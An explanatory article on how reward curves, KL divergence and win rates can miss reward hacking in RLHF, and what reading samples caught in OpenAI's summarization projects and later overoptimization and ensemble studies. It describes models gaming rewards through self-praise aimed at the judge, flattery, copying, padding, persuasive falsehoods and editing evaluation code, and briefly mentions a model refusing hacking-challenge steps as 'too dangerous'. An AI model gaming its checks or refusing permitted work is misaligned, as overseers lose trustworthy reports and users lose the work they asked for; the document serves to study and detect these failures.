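# What manual sample inspection caught that reward curves and win rates missed in language-model training

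## What do reward curves, KL divergence and win rates measure, and what does reading samples add?

A language model is a program that continues a prompt by assigning a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, sampling one, and repeating until the answer is complete. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of text, then train it further to make its answers useful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for this later stage. People compare answers, a separate model learns to predict which ones they pick, and developers then train the language model to produce answers that the separate model scores higher.

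The score only approximates what people want, so a model sometimes learns to raise the score without doing the task any better. Researchers call this an exploit, or a reward hack. Developers can look for exploits in averages over many outputs, or they can read the outputs.

### One training step

The policy is the model being trained, and the reference model is the model from which training starts. In one step, the training program draws a prompt x from a dataset and the policy samples an output y. A reward model, which is a language model fitted to human comparisons, gives x and y a single score, r(x, y). The program then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring outputs more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT, with reward signals from several sources added together.

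Each score applies to a whole answer, since one prompt and one completion make up a complete episode, as Lambert (2026) explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A 300-word answer with one false sentence therefore gets one number, and nobody can tell from that number which sentence is false. Training also produces far more answers than any team reads, so training reports consist of averages. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI project, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained each policy on 2 million episodes, in batches of 512 or 1,024, and their summarization models drew on 60,000 human comparisons.

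Training as a whole pursues this objective:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy ‖ reference)

E[r(x, y)] is the average reward over prompts and sampled outputs. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized. A larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to gain reward. In practice, the program applies the penalty by subtracting from each output's score β times the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability for that output to the reference model's. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gives two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps outputs close to those the reward model was trained on.

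The term r is called the proxy reward because it is the only part of this formula that represents what people want. It can come from a reward model, an LLM judge (a language model that scores or compares outputs, often by checking a list of criteria), or automatic tests such as unit tests for code.

### What each number averages

Each point on the proxy reward curve is the average score of all outputs in a batch at one training step. The scale is arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues set it so that the reference model's outputs have mean 0 and variance 1, so a reading of 2 means that the average output scores two standard deviations above the reference model's average. The curve doesn't show how the outputs achieved their scores. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, warns that "a rising reward curve alone can be misleading."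 Where tests supply the reward, the equivalent number is a pass rate. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the British government's AI Security Institute calls average pass rates useful but liable to hide important nuances.

A gold reward score is also an average of scores from a model, but training does not optimize against that model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy models on those labels, and then trained the policy against a proxy. Scoring the policy's outputs with both models shows whether the scores diverge, as they do under overoptimization, when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Outside such experiments, the gold score is often missing. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026)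 describes the reward and KL curves as the standard dashboard, and notes that production teams frequently skip the separate gold evaluation or run it only on the final model.

KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, without judging the quality of its outputs. The program samples outputs from the policy, subtracts each output's log probability under the reference model from its log probability under the policy, and averages the differences, which are measured in nats. If the policy produces a certain sentence once in a thousand tries and the reference model produces it once in a million, the difference for that sentence is ln(1,000), or about 6.9 nats. Identical models have a divergence of zero. Researchers watch the figure partly because a very large value can point to a bug or a broken model, according to Lambert. A policy can reach the same divergence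 by giving better answers or worse ones.

A win rate is the share of prompts for which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Stiennon and colleagues had human judges compare models' summaries with summaries written by people. The judges preferred the model's summary 61% of the time for a small model trained on human feedback, and 43% of the time for a model ten times its size without such training. An LLM judge's verdict can depend on the order of the two answers, so *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) shows the judge each pair in both orders, awards a win only if both verdicts agree, and counts everything else as a tie worth half a point. Under this rule, 50 wins, 30 losses and 20 ties give a win rate of 60%.

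Companies with a public product can also run an A/B test, in which a small share of users gets the new model. OpenAI says these tests provide rates of thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences in side-by-side comparisons, and usage patterns. These are all totals or averages over people who wanted an answer and were not auditing the model.

Reward curves, KL divergence and win rates cover every output in a batch, which no reader can do, and they reveal differences too small to notice by reading.

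### One output in six records

In an invented example, the prompt asks when the Suez Canal opened. The reference model would answer "In 1869." After some weeks of training, the policy writes: "What a great question! The Suez Canal, a triumph of engineering, opened in 1859 after years of careful planning. This answer is accurate, complete and well structured." The numbers below are also invented and assume a batch of 512 outputs.

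| Record | Entry for this output | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 2.4, against a batch average of 1.5 | Raises the average by about 0.002 |
| Gold reward | 0.3, below average | Lowers the gold average slightly, if anyone computes it |
| KL divergence | 12 nats | One term in an average |
| Win rate, LLM judge | Preferred to "In 1869" in both orders | One more win |
| A/B test | Thumbs up from a user who did not know the date | One more positive rating |
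| Reader's notes | "Wrong year: digging began in 1859. Praises the question. Vouches for itself in the last sentence. Do other outputs do this?" | A question to pursue |

Similar self-praise also appears in real training. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares two ways of preparing a model for training in which an LLM judge scores science answers against a rubric. The final average scores were close, at 0.830 and 0.894, but did not show how often the models praised their own answers. A phrase search flagged 75.2% of the first model's responses, and 1.7% of the second's, for statements such as claims to have met the rubric. When the same judge regraded the flagged responses under an instruction to give no credit for such claims alone, the first model's overall score fell to 0.404 and the second's to 0.889.

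### Why labeling is not inspection

The table's last row comes from sample inspection, which is open-ended reading of individual outputs or transcripts by someone free to notice any problem. Paid labelers also read outputs by the thousand, but they answer fixed questions, so a project with human judges has not necessarily had its samples inspected. Ziegler and colleagues showed labelers four texts and asked for the best one. Stiennon and colleagues asked for the better of two summaries and, in a separate exercise, for ratings of coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The researchers then combined the answers into a reward model or a win rate, so a human win rate is an aggregate just as an LLM judge's is. Stiennon and colleagues also ran a chat room for their labelers' questions, where a remark could reach a researcher but could not affect the win rate.

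Ziegler and colleagues called it "perilous" to evaluate their own model with the same group of labelers whose choices had trained it. A good result shows that the model fits those labelers' judgments, but it doesn't show whether the judgments capture what matters. So they printed samples for readers to judge.

*Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) gives instructions for open coding, a technique from qualitative social research, that show how an inspector's work differs from a labeler's. A code is a short name for a kind of behavior. The coder reads the full log before naming what happens in it, quotes the most telling fragment, and distrusts any code that could have been written before opening the log. The question a labeler answers fails this test by design, because it is written before the output exists.

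Less formal versions are common. At OpenAI, experienced staff try out each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", which are meant to catch what automated evaluations and A/B tests miss. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) defines a related habit, vibe-testing, as evaluation in which people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. Of the paper's 51 survey respondents, 86% said they had used a model that felt significantly different from its benchmark scores. The respondents were volunteers from social media, mostly technical users, so the figure shows that the impression is widespread in that group but not whether it was right.

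Developers can correct for padding, but only after someone has noticed it. AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts with an LLM judge, offers a length-controlled win rate, which *SP^2DPO* (2026) describes as an estimate of how often a model would win if both answers had the same length. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that benchmark designers cannot anticipate every exploit, and that agents have already found ones nobody foresaw.

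Reading samples can reveal a problem but not how widespread it is. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers from several government institutes and independent evaluators, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) tell analysts to look at the data by hand but add that exploration alone is not rigorous evidence. In their example, they alternate between reading and counting to investigate why a model did unexpectedly badly on a set of hacking challenges. Low-scoring transcripts showed the model declining key steps as "too dangerous". A keyword search for such phrases found a few cases, and further reading showed that the search had missed refusals worded differently.

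### The main kinds of exploit

Many different behaviors can earn the same score. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way a scoring system compresses truthfulness, tone, safety and many other qualities into one number. As a result, a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score.

- *Collapse into a template*: the policy produces nearly the same high-scoring text whatever the prompt, as when a reward model in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) had learned to favor apologies.
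- *Copying*: the policy lifts whole sentences from its input, which is an easy way to be accurate.
- *Padding and formatting*: extra length, headings and lists make an answer look thorough; Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, calls length the easiest feature to over-optimize.
- *Flattery*: the answer praises the user or agrees with them, and the user rates it higher.
- *Persuasive falsehood*: a wrong answer has the confident tone and orderly steps of a right one.
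- *Gaming of tests*: the model passes an automatic check without doing the task, for instance by returning hard-coded solutions or editing the evaluation code, both of which Kirgis and colleagues list among documented cases.

### Where to start reading

The outputs with the highest reward are a natural place to begin, and the reason lies in the objective. As Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) set out in *Chasing the Tail*, the policy that maximizes it gives each output a probability proportional to

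reference(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

A response's probability grows exponentially with its reward, so an error at the top of the reward scale does far more harm than one at the bottom. Zhang and colleagues calculated how different faults in the proxy reward affect the win rate. If the proxy reverses the order of the best responses, the win rate can look acceptable at small KL but collapses as KL grows. If the proxy ranks only the top 10% of responses correctly, the win rate still comes close to the best possible at moderate KL.

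*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of the mechanism. A model has three possible outputs, with probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, but the faulty reward gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so the worst output, which is also the rarest, scores highest. With β at 0.005, the formula above raises that output's probability from 2% to 69%. Average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.63, while average quality drops from 0.74 to 0.55. A reader who sorted the starting model's outputs by reward before training would have found the worst one at the top of the list.

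*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports that a reward model placed a long, step-by-step answer to a mathematics problem at the 99.8th percentile, although the answer was wrong and ignored the required format. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, exploits were more common among samples whose proxy reward had risen during training than among samples overall, which suggests reading the samples whose reward rose most as well as those with the highest scores. Dubois and colleagues also recommend reading samples with very low scores, cases that barely passed or failed, and successful runs that took suspiciously few steps. Selecting samples in these ways helps find exploits, but estimating the share of all outputs that contain an exploit requires a random sample.

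## What did readers find in the first language models trained on human preferences?

In 2019 and 2020, OpenAI published two of the earliest projects that trained language models on human preferences. Both dealt mainly with summaries, which are short enough to check against the original text, and both papers include raw outputs alongside the scores.

### A summarizer that copied

In the 2019 project, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, to summarize posts from the social network Reddit and news articles. The posts came from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset, which includes a summary of each post by its author. The articles came from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which includes human-written highlights. The main model learned from all 60,000 human comparisons.

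To evaluate the model, the team had three labelers vote between its summary and a competing one for each of 1,024 texts per dataset. The table gives the share of texts on which the model's summary won the vote.

| Rival | TL;DR | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| The human-written summaries themselves | 96% | 84% |
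| The first three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The trained model did suspiciously well against human writers, which worried Ziegler and colleagues. The last row offers another clue, because labelers preferred the lead-3 baseline to the trained model's summaries on both datasets. Lead-3 simply takes the first three sentences of a text and requires no learning.

ROUGE, a standard automatic score that measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with the human-written one, favored the model that the labelers had rejected. On the news articles, the trained model averaged 28.7 and the imitation model averaged 31.1, although labelers had preferred the trained model in four votes out of five. ROUGE didn't detect copying either, since lead-3, which simply copies an article's first three sentences, scored 31.6 on the same articles. Someone with only the win rates and the ROUGE scores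 could see that they conflicted, but not why.

The printed samples show why. One news article is about Google launching a phone service. The model's summary copies two sentences word for word from near the top of the article and omits the price and the partner networks, which the human-written summary includes. In a Reddit post about a disputed vote count, the writer argues that nobody yet knows what went wrong and gives a hypothetical example in which a machine shows 120 votes but officials reported 100. The model's summary copies only that example, without the "E.g." in front of it, so someone who read only the summary would think the example had actually happened.

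Counts confirmed the copying that the samples suggested. The model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on TL;DR and 98% of the time on CNN/Daily Mail. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a shorter account of the project, reports that 29% of the trained model's summary sentences on TL;DR and 2.5% on CNN/Daily Mail do not appear in the source, compared with 98.9% and 96.7% for the human writers. An exact-match count can also miss copying that a reader would spot. In a sample about a musician, the model dropped only the word "complicated" from a source sentence, which is enough to make the sentence count as new.

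The model copied selectively. It opened with the first three words of the post in 28.3% of TL;DR summaries, but in only 0.2% when the post began with a greeting or filler word such as "hi" or "okay". Ziegler and colleagues called their models "smart copiers", but noted that GPT-2 already skipped such openings before it was trained on human preferences, so they could not show that the reward model had learned to do more than reward copying.

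They also read summaries of 30 texts from each dataset to see whether the source supported every statement. For the copying model, 26 of 30 TL;DR summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries passed. For the imitation model, only 8 TL;DR summaries and 19 news summaries passed. It often failed by swapping names or merging sentences that did not belong together. With only 30 texts, 26 passes are compatible with a true rate from about 70% to 95%, and 8 passes with a rate from roughly 14% to 44%, so chance does not explain the TL;DR gap.

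Results from another model make it harder to call copying simply a fault. The team started with the imitation model and then trained it on labelers' choices. This version copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on TL;DR and 30% on the news, and it had the best ROUGE scores of all the trained models. But it was accurate on only 11 of 30 texts from TL;DR and 20 of 30 from the news, and labelers preferred the copying model to it by 80% to 20% on TL;DR and 74% to 26% on the news.

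One of the two explanations Ziegler and colleagues offered for the copying is that it is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions told labelers to mark down summaries that contained information absent from the text, but did not mention copying. GPT-2 sometimes copied before preference training, and those summaries were accurate, so labelers chose them and training made copying more common.

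That does not explain why labelers also preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The other explanation is that labelers wanted to work quickly and had found a shortcut, which OpenAI describes as "if the summary copies, then select it." Recognizing a copied sentence takes far less time than checking a paraphrase against an article. Training and labeling also ran at the same time, so the project needed each label back within about half an hour. The team often discovered a drop in label quality only after a run had ended.

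Later evidence supports the shortcut explanation less well for news than for Reddit. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely in their 2020 project, but the labelers still preferred lead-3 to the human-written news summaries. The researchers examined the 20 of 143 comparisons in which lead-3 won by a wide margin. Of these 20 human-written summaries, thirteen omitted a key point and ten contained information that was not in the article, probably because the news sites had written them as highlights for people who could already see the headline. The researchers concluded that the labelers' judgments were reasonable.

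On Reddit posts, the 2020 labelers rated simple copying poorly, whereas the 2019 labelers had preferred lead-3, which copies the first three sentences, to the human-written summary 97% of the time. Haste may explain much of that difference, but the 2020 team had also filtered out weak human summaries. One human-written summary in the 2019 samples reads, in full, "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a careful labeler could reasonably prefer three copied sentences to that.

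### A reversed sign

Ziegler and colleagues also describe a training run in which a bug, introduced while they were reorganizing the code, reversed the sign of the reward. The model was supposed to continue a passage from a book in a positive, happy tone, and the team had instructed labelers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative. The model soon produced nothing but sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening.

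A reversed reward normally produces gibberish, which is easy to notice. In terms of the training objective, the possibilities are:

- correct training: maximize r − β · KL
- the whole expression reversed: maximize −r + β · KL
- the whole expression reversed, and the penalty's own sign reversed as well: maximize −r − β · KL

The expression −r + β · KL rewards the policy for moving away from ordinary language, so the text becomes incoherent. OpenAI's bug also reversed the KL penalty. Because the penalty was reversed twice, it still kept the text fluent, while the score stayed reversed. OpenAI never published the faulty code, so this reconstruction follows *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a 2024 video script by Jai and a co-author who goes by Writer. The script suggests that someone may have deleted a single minus sign.

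Checks on drift or fluency would not have caught the problem. Suppose GPT-2 is equally likely to produce a friendly continuation, which scores +1, and an obscene one, which scores −1, and that β is 0.5. Correct training makes the friendly continuation exp(2/0.5), or about 55, times as probable as the obscene one, and faulty training reverses that ratio. The KL divergence from GPT-2 is about 0.6 nats in both cases. A grammar check would also have missed it because the sentences were still normal English.

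The same paper describes a more ordinary failure. When the team trained a policy to raise an automatic sentiment score without any KL penalty, the average score reached about +8.0, or a 99.97% probability that the text is positive. The policy continued all three unrelated openings shown in the paper with the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The KL divergence or one look at the output would have exposed this policy, whereas the text from the run with the reversed sign would have alarmed only someone who read it for meaning.

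The reward curve could have revealed the bug, depending on what the team plotted. The reward model's raw score would have fallen from the start, but the quantity the program was maximizing would have risen, as it does in a normal run. In any case, the researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

Labelers apparently read the outputs during the run, but their low ratings made the problem worse. Jai and Writer explain that each low rating helped the reward model recognize what people disliked, and the reversed sign then trained the language model to produce it. The labelers could rate or rank the outputs, but they had no way to halt the run.

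Ziegler and colleagues therefore proposed a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets assembly-line workers stop production when they notice a defect. Their version would have let any labeler stop the training.

### One template for every post

Stiennon and colleagues changed the procedure in response to the copying result. They alternated between gathering large batches of comparisons and retraining their models, rather than collecting labels during training. They also read many summaries themselves before writing the instructions, answered labelers' questions, and tracked how often labelers agreed with the researchers.

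Copying no longer dominated the summaries. The team measured it by finding the longest sequence of word pairs that a summary shared, in order, with the post, and dividing its length by the number of word pairs in the summary. For models with 6.7 billion parameters, the overlap was 46% after training on human feedback, 49% after training to imitate human summaries, and 61% before either kind of training. These figures can't be compared with the 2019 counts of whole sentences, but they show that preference training no longer made the larger model copy more. For the 1.3-billion-parameter model, overlap rose slightly, from 49% after imitation to 53% after human feedback.

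Working in batches also kept the reward model fixed throughout each run. If it overrated some kind of summary, the policy could learn to exploit the error with no new labels to correct it. To find out how far they could optimize a policy before the scores became useless, the team trained several policies against an earlier, 1.3-billion-parameter version of the reward model, varying β, the strength of the KL penalty. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones.

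A reward score can be converted into a predicted win rate, so the prediction and the labelers' actual choices fit on one graph. The team had trained the reward model so that the difference d between two summaries' scores gives the probability that a labeler prefers the higher-scoring one:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A difference of 0 predicts a win rate of 50%, a difference of 1 predicts 73%, and a difference of 3 predicts 95%.

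Labelers liked the summaries better after light optimization. With more optimization, the predicted preference kept rising while the real preference fell, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices. OpenAI's companion article, *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, reports that the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of human-written ones. Gao, Schulman and Hilton later fitted curves to this kind of rise and fall in real preference.

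The paper includes eight summaries from a policy that had drifted 250 nats from its starting point, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the paper's two main models. The task limited summaries to 48 tokens (a token is a word or word fragment). For a summary of that length, 250 nats is about 5.2 per token, which means that on average the policy made each token it wrote about 180 times as probable as the starting model would have.

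One of the posts is by a 28-year-old man who wonders whether he is too old to take up gymnastics. The normally trained model summarized this, a little oddly, as a question about whether it is too late "given I live in San Jose CA". The overoptimized policy's summary describes a "dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby for "logistics reasons", though the man had mentioned neither stubbornness nor logistics, and it ends with a crude plea to change this "policy".

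On its own this looks like a random breakdown. Reading several summaries together reveals a form with blanks to fill in.

| Subject of the post | Person at fault | What suffers, in the policy's words |
|---|---|---|
| Taking up gymnastics at 28 | "28yo dude" | "long term fitness progress" |
| A landlord who has not repaired a fridge | "landlord" | "lease" |
| A girlfriend who still talks to her ex | "girlfriend" | "smooth communication and relationship progress" |
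| Long unemployment and debt | "kid" | "forward employment mobility" |

All eight summaries contain "despite", "negatively effecting", a misspelling of "thoughtwise", "dumbass", "pls" and three question marks in a row. Six contain "stubbornly". Stiennon and colleagues say the summaries still convey the rough gist of the posts. Most do, but one turns a girlfriend who hides her own online activity into one who snoops on her partner.

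In *On learning to summarize* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist singled out the endings of the summaries. The reward model matched human preferences well on ordinary summaries, but it apparently gave high scores to summaries that ended with one particular rude phrase.

Another test in the paper suggests where part of the template came from. The researchers took summaries from a Reddit forum where people tell embarrassing stories without asking for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A 1.3-billion-parameter reward model scored the version with the question higher about 66% of the time, and a larger one did so about 25% of the time. The pleas for help in the overoptimized summaries look like an extreme form of the same bias. The complaints about other people's behavior may have a similar origin, since about two thirds of the posts in the dataset concern relationships, but nobody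 tested that. The "What should I do?" result also probably comes from a later version of the reward model than the one the policy exploited.

A template can be hard to remove even after someone spots it. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post, who had used the 2019 method to generate music, describes deliberately letting the policy drift, labeling the strange results, and adding those labels to the reward model's training data. The policy then produced slightly different outputs of the same kind. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that a few labeled examples may not train a reward model to recognize a whole family of bad outputs.

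In this experiment, the drop in win rate, as judged by labelers, was enough to show that training had gone too far. The samples showed what the policy was doing instead of summarizing. ROUGE would have been a poor substitute for the labelers. Its rankings matched theirs in about 57% of comparisons between the imitation model's summaries, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from a model trained on human feedback.

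Asking labelers to vote again exposed the template in 2020 because the policy had exploited errors in the reward model that the labelers did not share. It did not expose the copying in 2019 because the labelers themselves rewarded copying, so they gave the same answer again.

Nostalgebraist was concerned that the labelers who judged the final models in the 2020 paper's main results had apparently also supplied the training data. Ziegler and colleagues had raised the same concern about their own results. The overoptimization experiment only partly addresses this concern, because it shows that labelers will reject a policy whose output is bad enough, but not that they will notice a pattern in the output that they like. OpenAI reports, for example, that labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and that the models converged on the longest length allowed.

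Human comparisons were also expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours of labelers' time for their training data alone. When Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced the project with openly available models in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, they used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, to judge the win rates. That made it affordable to repeat the training with four random seeds at each of three model sizes, but the win rates now depended on a model's estimate of human judgment instead of the human judgment that had exposed the 2020 collapse.

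## What do gold reward models and KL divergence reveal, and what do they miss?

Stiennon and colleagues could show real preference rising and then falling because labelers judged summaries from every policy in the experiment. Tracing such curves precisely for many reward models and many amounts of optimization would take far more labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore replaced the labelers with a reward model and measured the amount of optimization in KL divergence.

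### A reward model in place of people

As their gold model, Gao and colleagues used the reward model OpenAI had built for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. It scored pairs of answers from the starting policy, and the researchers always labeled the higher-scoring answer as preferred. The proxies trained on these labels had 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the largest was half the gold model's size.

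The researchers then optimized against a proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning (RL). The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest proxy score. A formula gives the KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers therefore costs about 5.9 nats.

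With d standing for √KL, two simple curves fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- RL: R = d(α − β ln d)

R is the gain in gold score over the starting policy. The coefficient α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization pulls it down. The coefficients differ between best-of-n and RL. For best-of-n, both change smoothly with the size of the proxy, but for RL only β changed, and a single α fitted every proxy size. The best-of-n formula was chosen after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and its prediction then held at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The RL formula probably fails close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

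### Where the curves peak

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The gain falls back to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL. The table works through an example with invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.2.

| d | KL (nats) | Answers sampled per prompt | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
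| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 (peak) |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.8 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

The gain is 0.8 at both 1 nat and 16 nats, so a team that computes the gold score only for its final model can't tell whether the policy was still improving or had passed its peak.

For RL, the slope of the gold score is α − β − β ln d, so the score peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting value at d = exp(α/β), which is about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the KL at the peak. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the score peaks at about 20 nats and returns to its starting value at about 148. Using the best-of-n value of β = 0.2 in the RL formula would move the peak to nearly 3,000 nats, so coefficients from one method can't be used for the other.

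RL used far more KL than best-of-n to produce the same improvement or the same damage, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how hard different methods have optimized. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more alike.

Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons gave better gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL. Adding a KL penalty didn't change the gold score at any given KL, so it had the same effect as stopping the run earlier. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

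### Biases that the gold model shares

A gold score reveals an error only if the gold model and the proxy disagree about it. Each model's score for an answer can be written as a sum:

- gold = quality + shared bias
- proxy = quality + shared bias + the proxy's own error

Subtracting the gold score from the proxy score cancels any bias the two models share and leaves the proxy's own error. If both models overrate long answers by the same amount, the policy learns to write longer answers and both scores rise without a gap opening between them. In the 2019 summarization project, the labelers preferred copied summaries, so a gold model trained on their choices would have scored those summaries highly.

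Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their design is that it measures the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They also note that real reward models may closely resemble each other, in which case results from the synthetic setup might not carry over.

Outside synthetic experiments, a second reward model can roughly substitute for the gold model. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized against only one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This check can catch errors that come from one half of the data, but it can miss errors shared by both halves, which came from the same collection of human choices. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting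 Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem by planting a known bias in one judge and keeping a clean judge for comparison, but a team training a real product doesn't know which biases to exclude.

### Ensembles of reward models

If separately trained reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should make each model's mistakes harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested three ways of combining the scores of five proxies: taking the mean, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. The invented scores below show how the rules behave. The last column subtracts half the variance.

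| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Bad, overrated by one model | 2, 2, 2, 2, 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Bad, overrated by all five | 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the sound one, and the two conservative rules correct that. None of the rules helps with the third answer.

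Coste and colleagues followed the design of Gao and colleagues but used openly available models. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, the proxy reward models had 7 million to 1.3 billion, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. The five proxies in an ensemble were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human labelers disagree.

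The two conservative rules showed no overoptimization in best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500. Compared with the average single proxy, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones, though averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy. With RL, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single proxy needed a penalty twenty times as large, which lowered its performance considerably.

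The size of the benefit depends on the metric. In the noisy best-of-n runs, the conservative rules improved the average score by 75%, while the answers they chose beat those chosen by single proxies on about 58% of prompts, with the gold model as judge.

The paper also prints some answers. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the RL policy trained against a single proxy names the right one and then calls it a hub about a dozen times. Coste and colleagues consider this a clear case of overoptimization, in which the proxy had apparently learned to reward length whatever the content, and they describe the conservative policies' answers as strong. Those answers are less repetitive, but they get the airport's location wrong. It is about 14 miles south of downtown, while one conservative policy puts it 43 miles away and the other 70 miles to the east. The repetitive answer is the closest,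 at 10 miles. On a prompt about cloud computing, a conservative policy uses the phrase "access the data quickly and easily" four times in one answer. Small models often get facts wrong, and two prompts prove little about a policy, but the average gold scores don't show the factual errors or the repetition.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion with human preference data. They trained five versions of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then turned each version into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size.

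The 25 reward models scored almost the same on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Test accuracy did not show that optimizing a policy against these models would lead to different results.

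A larger reward model, trained on the same preference data, evaluated the results. In best-of-n sampling on the Reddit task, answers chosen by a single reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining, and to 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining.

Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that this judge shared errors with the models it was judging, so they also used PaLM 2, a Google model that was not trained on the preference data, as a judge. For policies trained with RL, PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking, with win rates falling as KL grew. The first judge, trained on the same data as the proxy, had overestimated the policies, an example of the shared-bias problem in a real system.

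The researchers then looked for ways in which the trained policies' outputs differed from both the starting policy's outputs and the preference data. They identified five by hand and wrote simple counts to track them:

- Assistant answers turned into lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had that format, whether labelers had preferred or rejected them, and the share among the policy's answers rose to about 50%.
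- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest sequence of characters that a Reddit summary shared with its post also doubled.
- Summaries from a policy trained for factual consistency became shorter.
- The same policy's summaries left out numbers.

The third change may partly result from the second, since a longer summary can share more text with its source. Leaving out numbers is an easy way to avoid getting them wrong, as copying was in 2019.

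Every member of each ensemble rewarded these changes, so combining their scores could not prevent them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models give usefully different scores to answers like those in their training data, but can all err in the same direction once a policy's answers are very different from that data.

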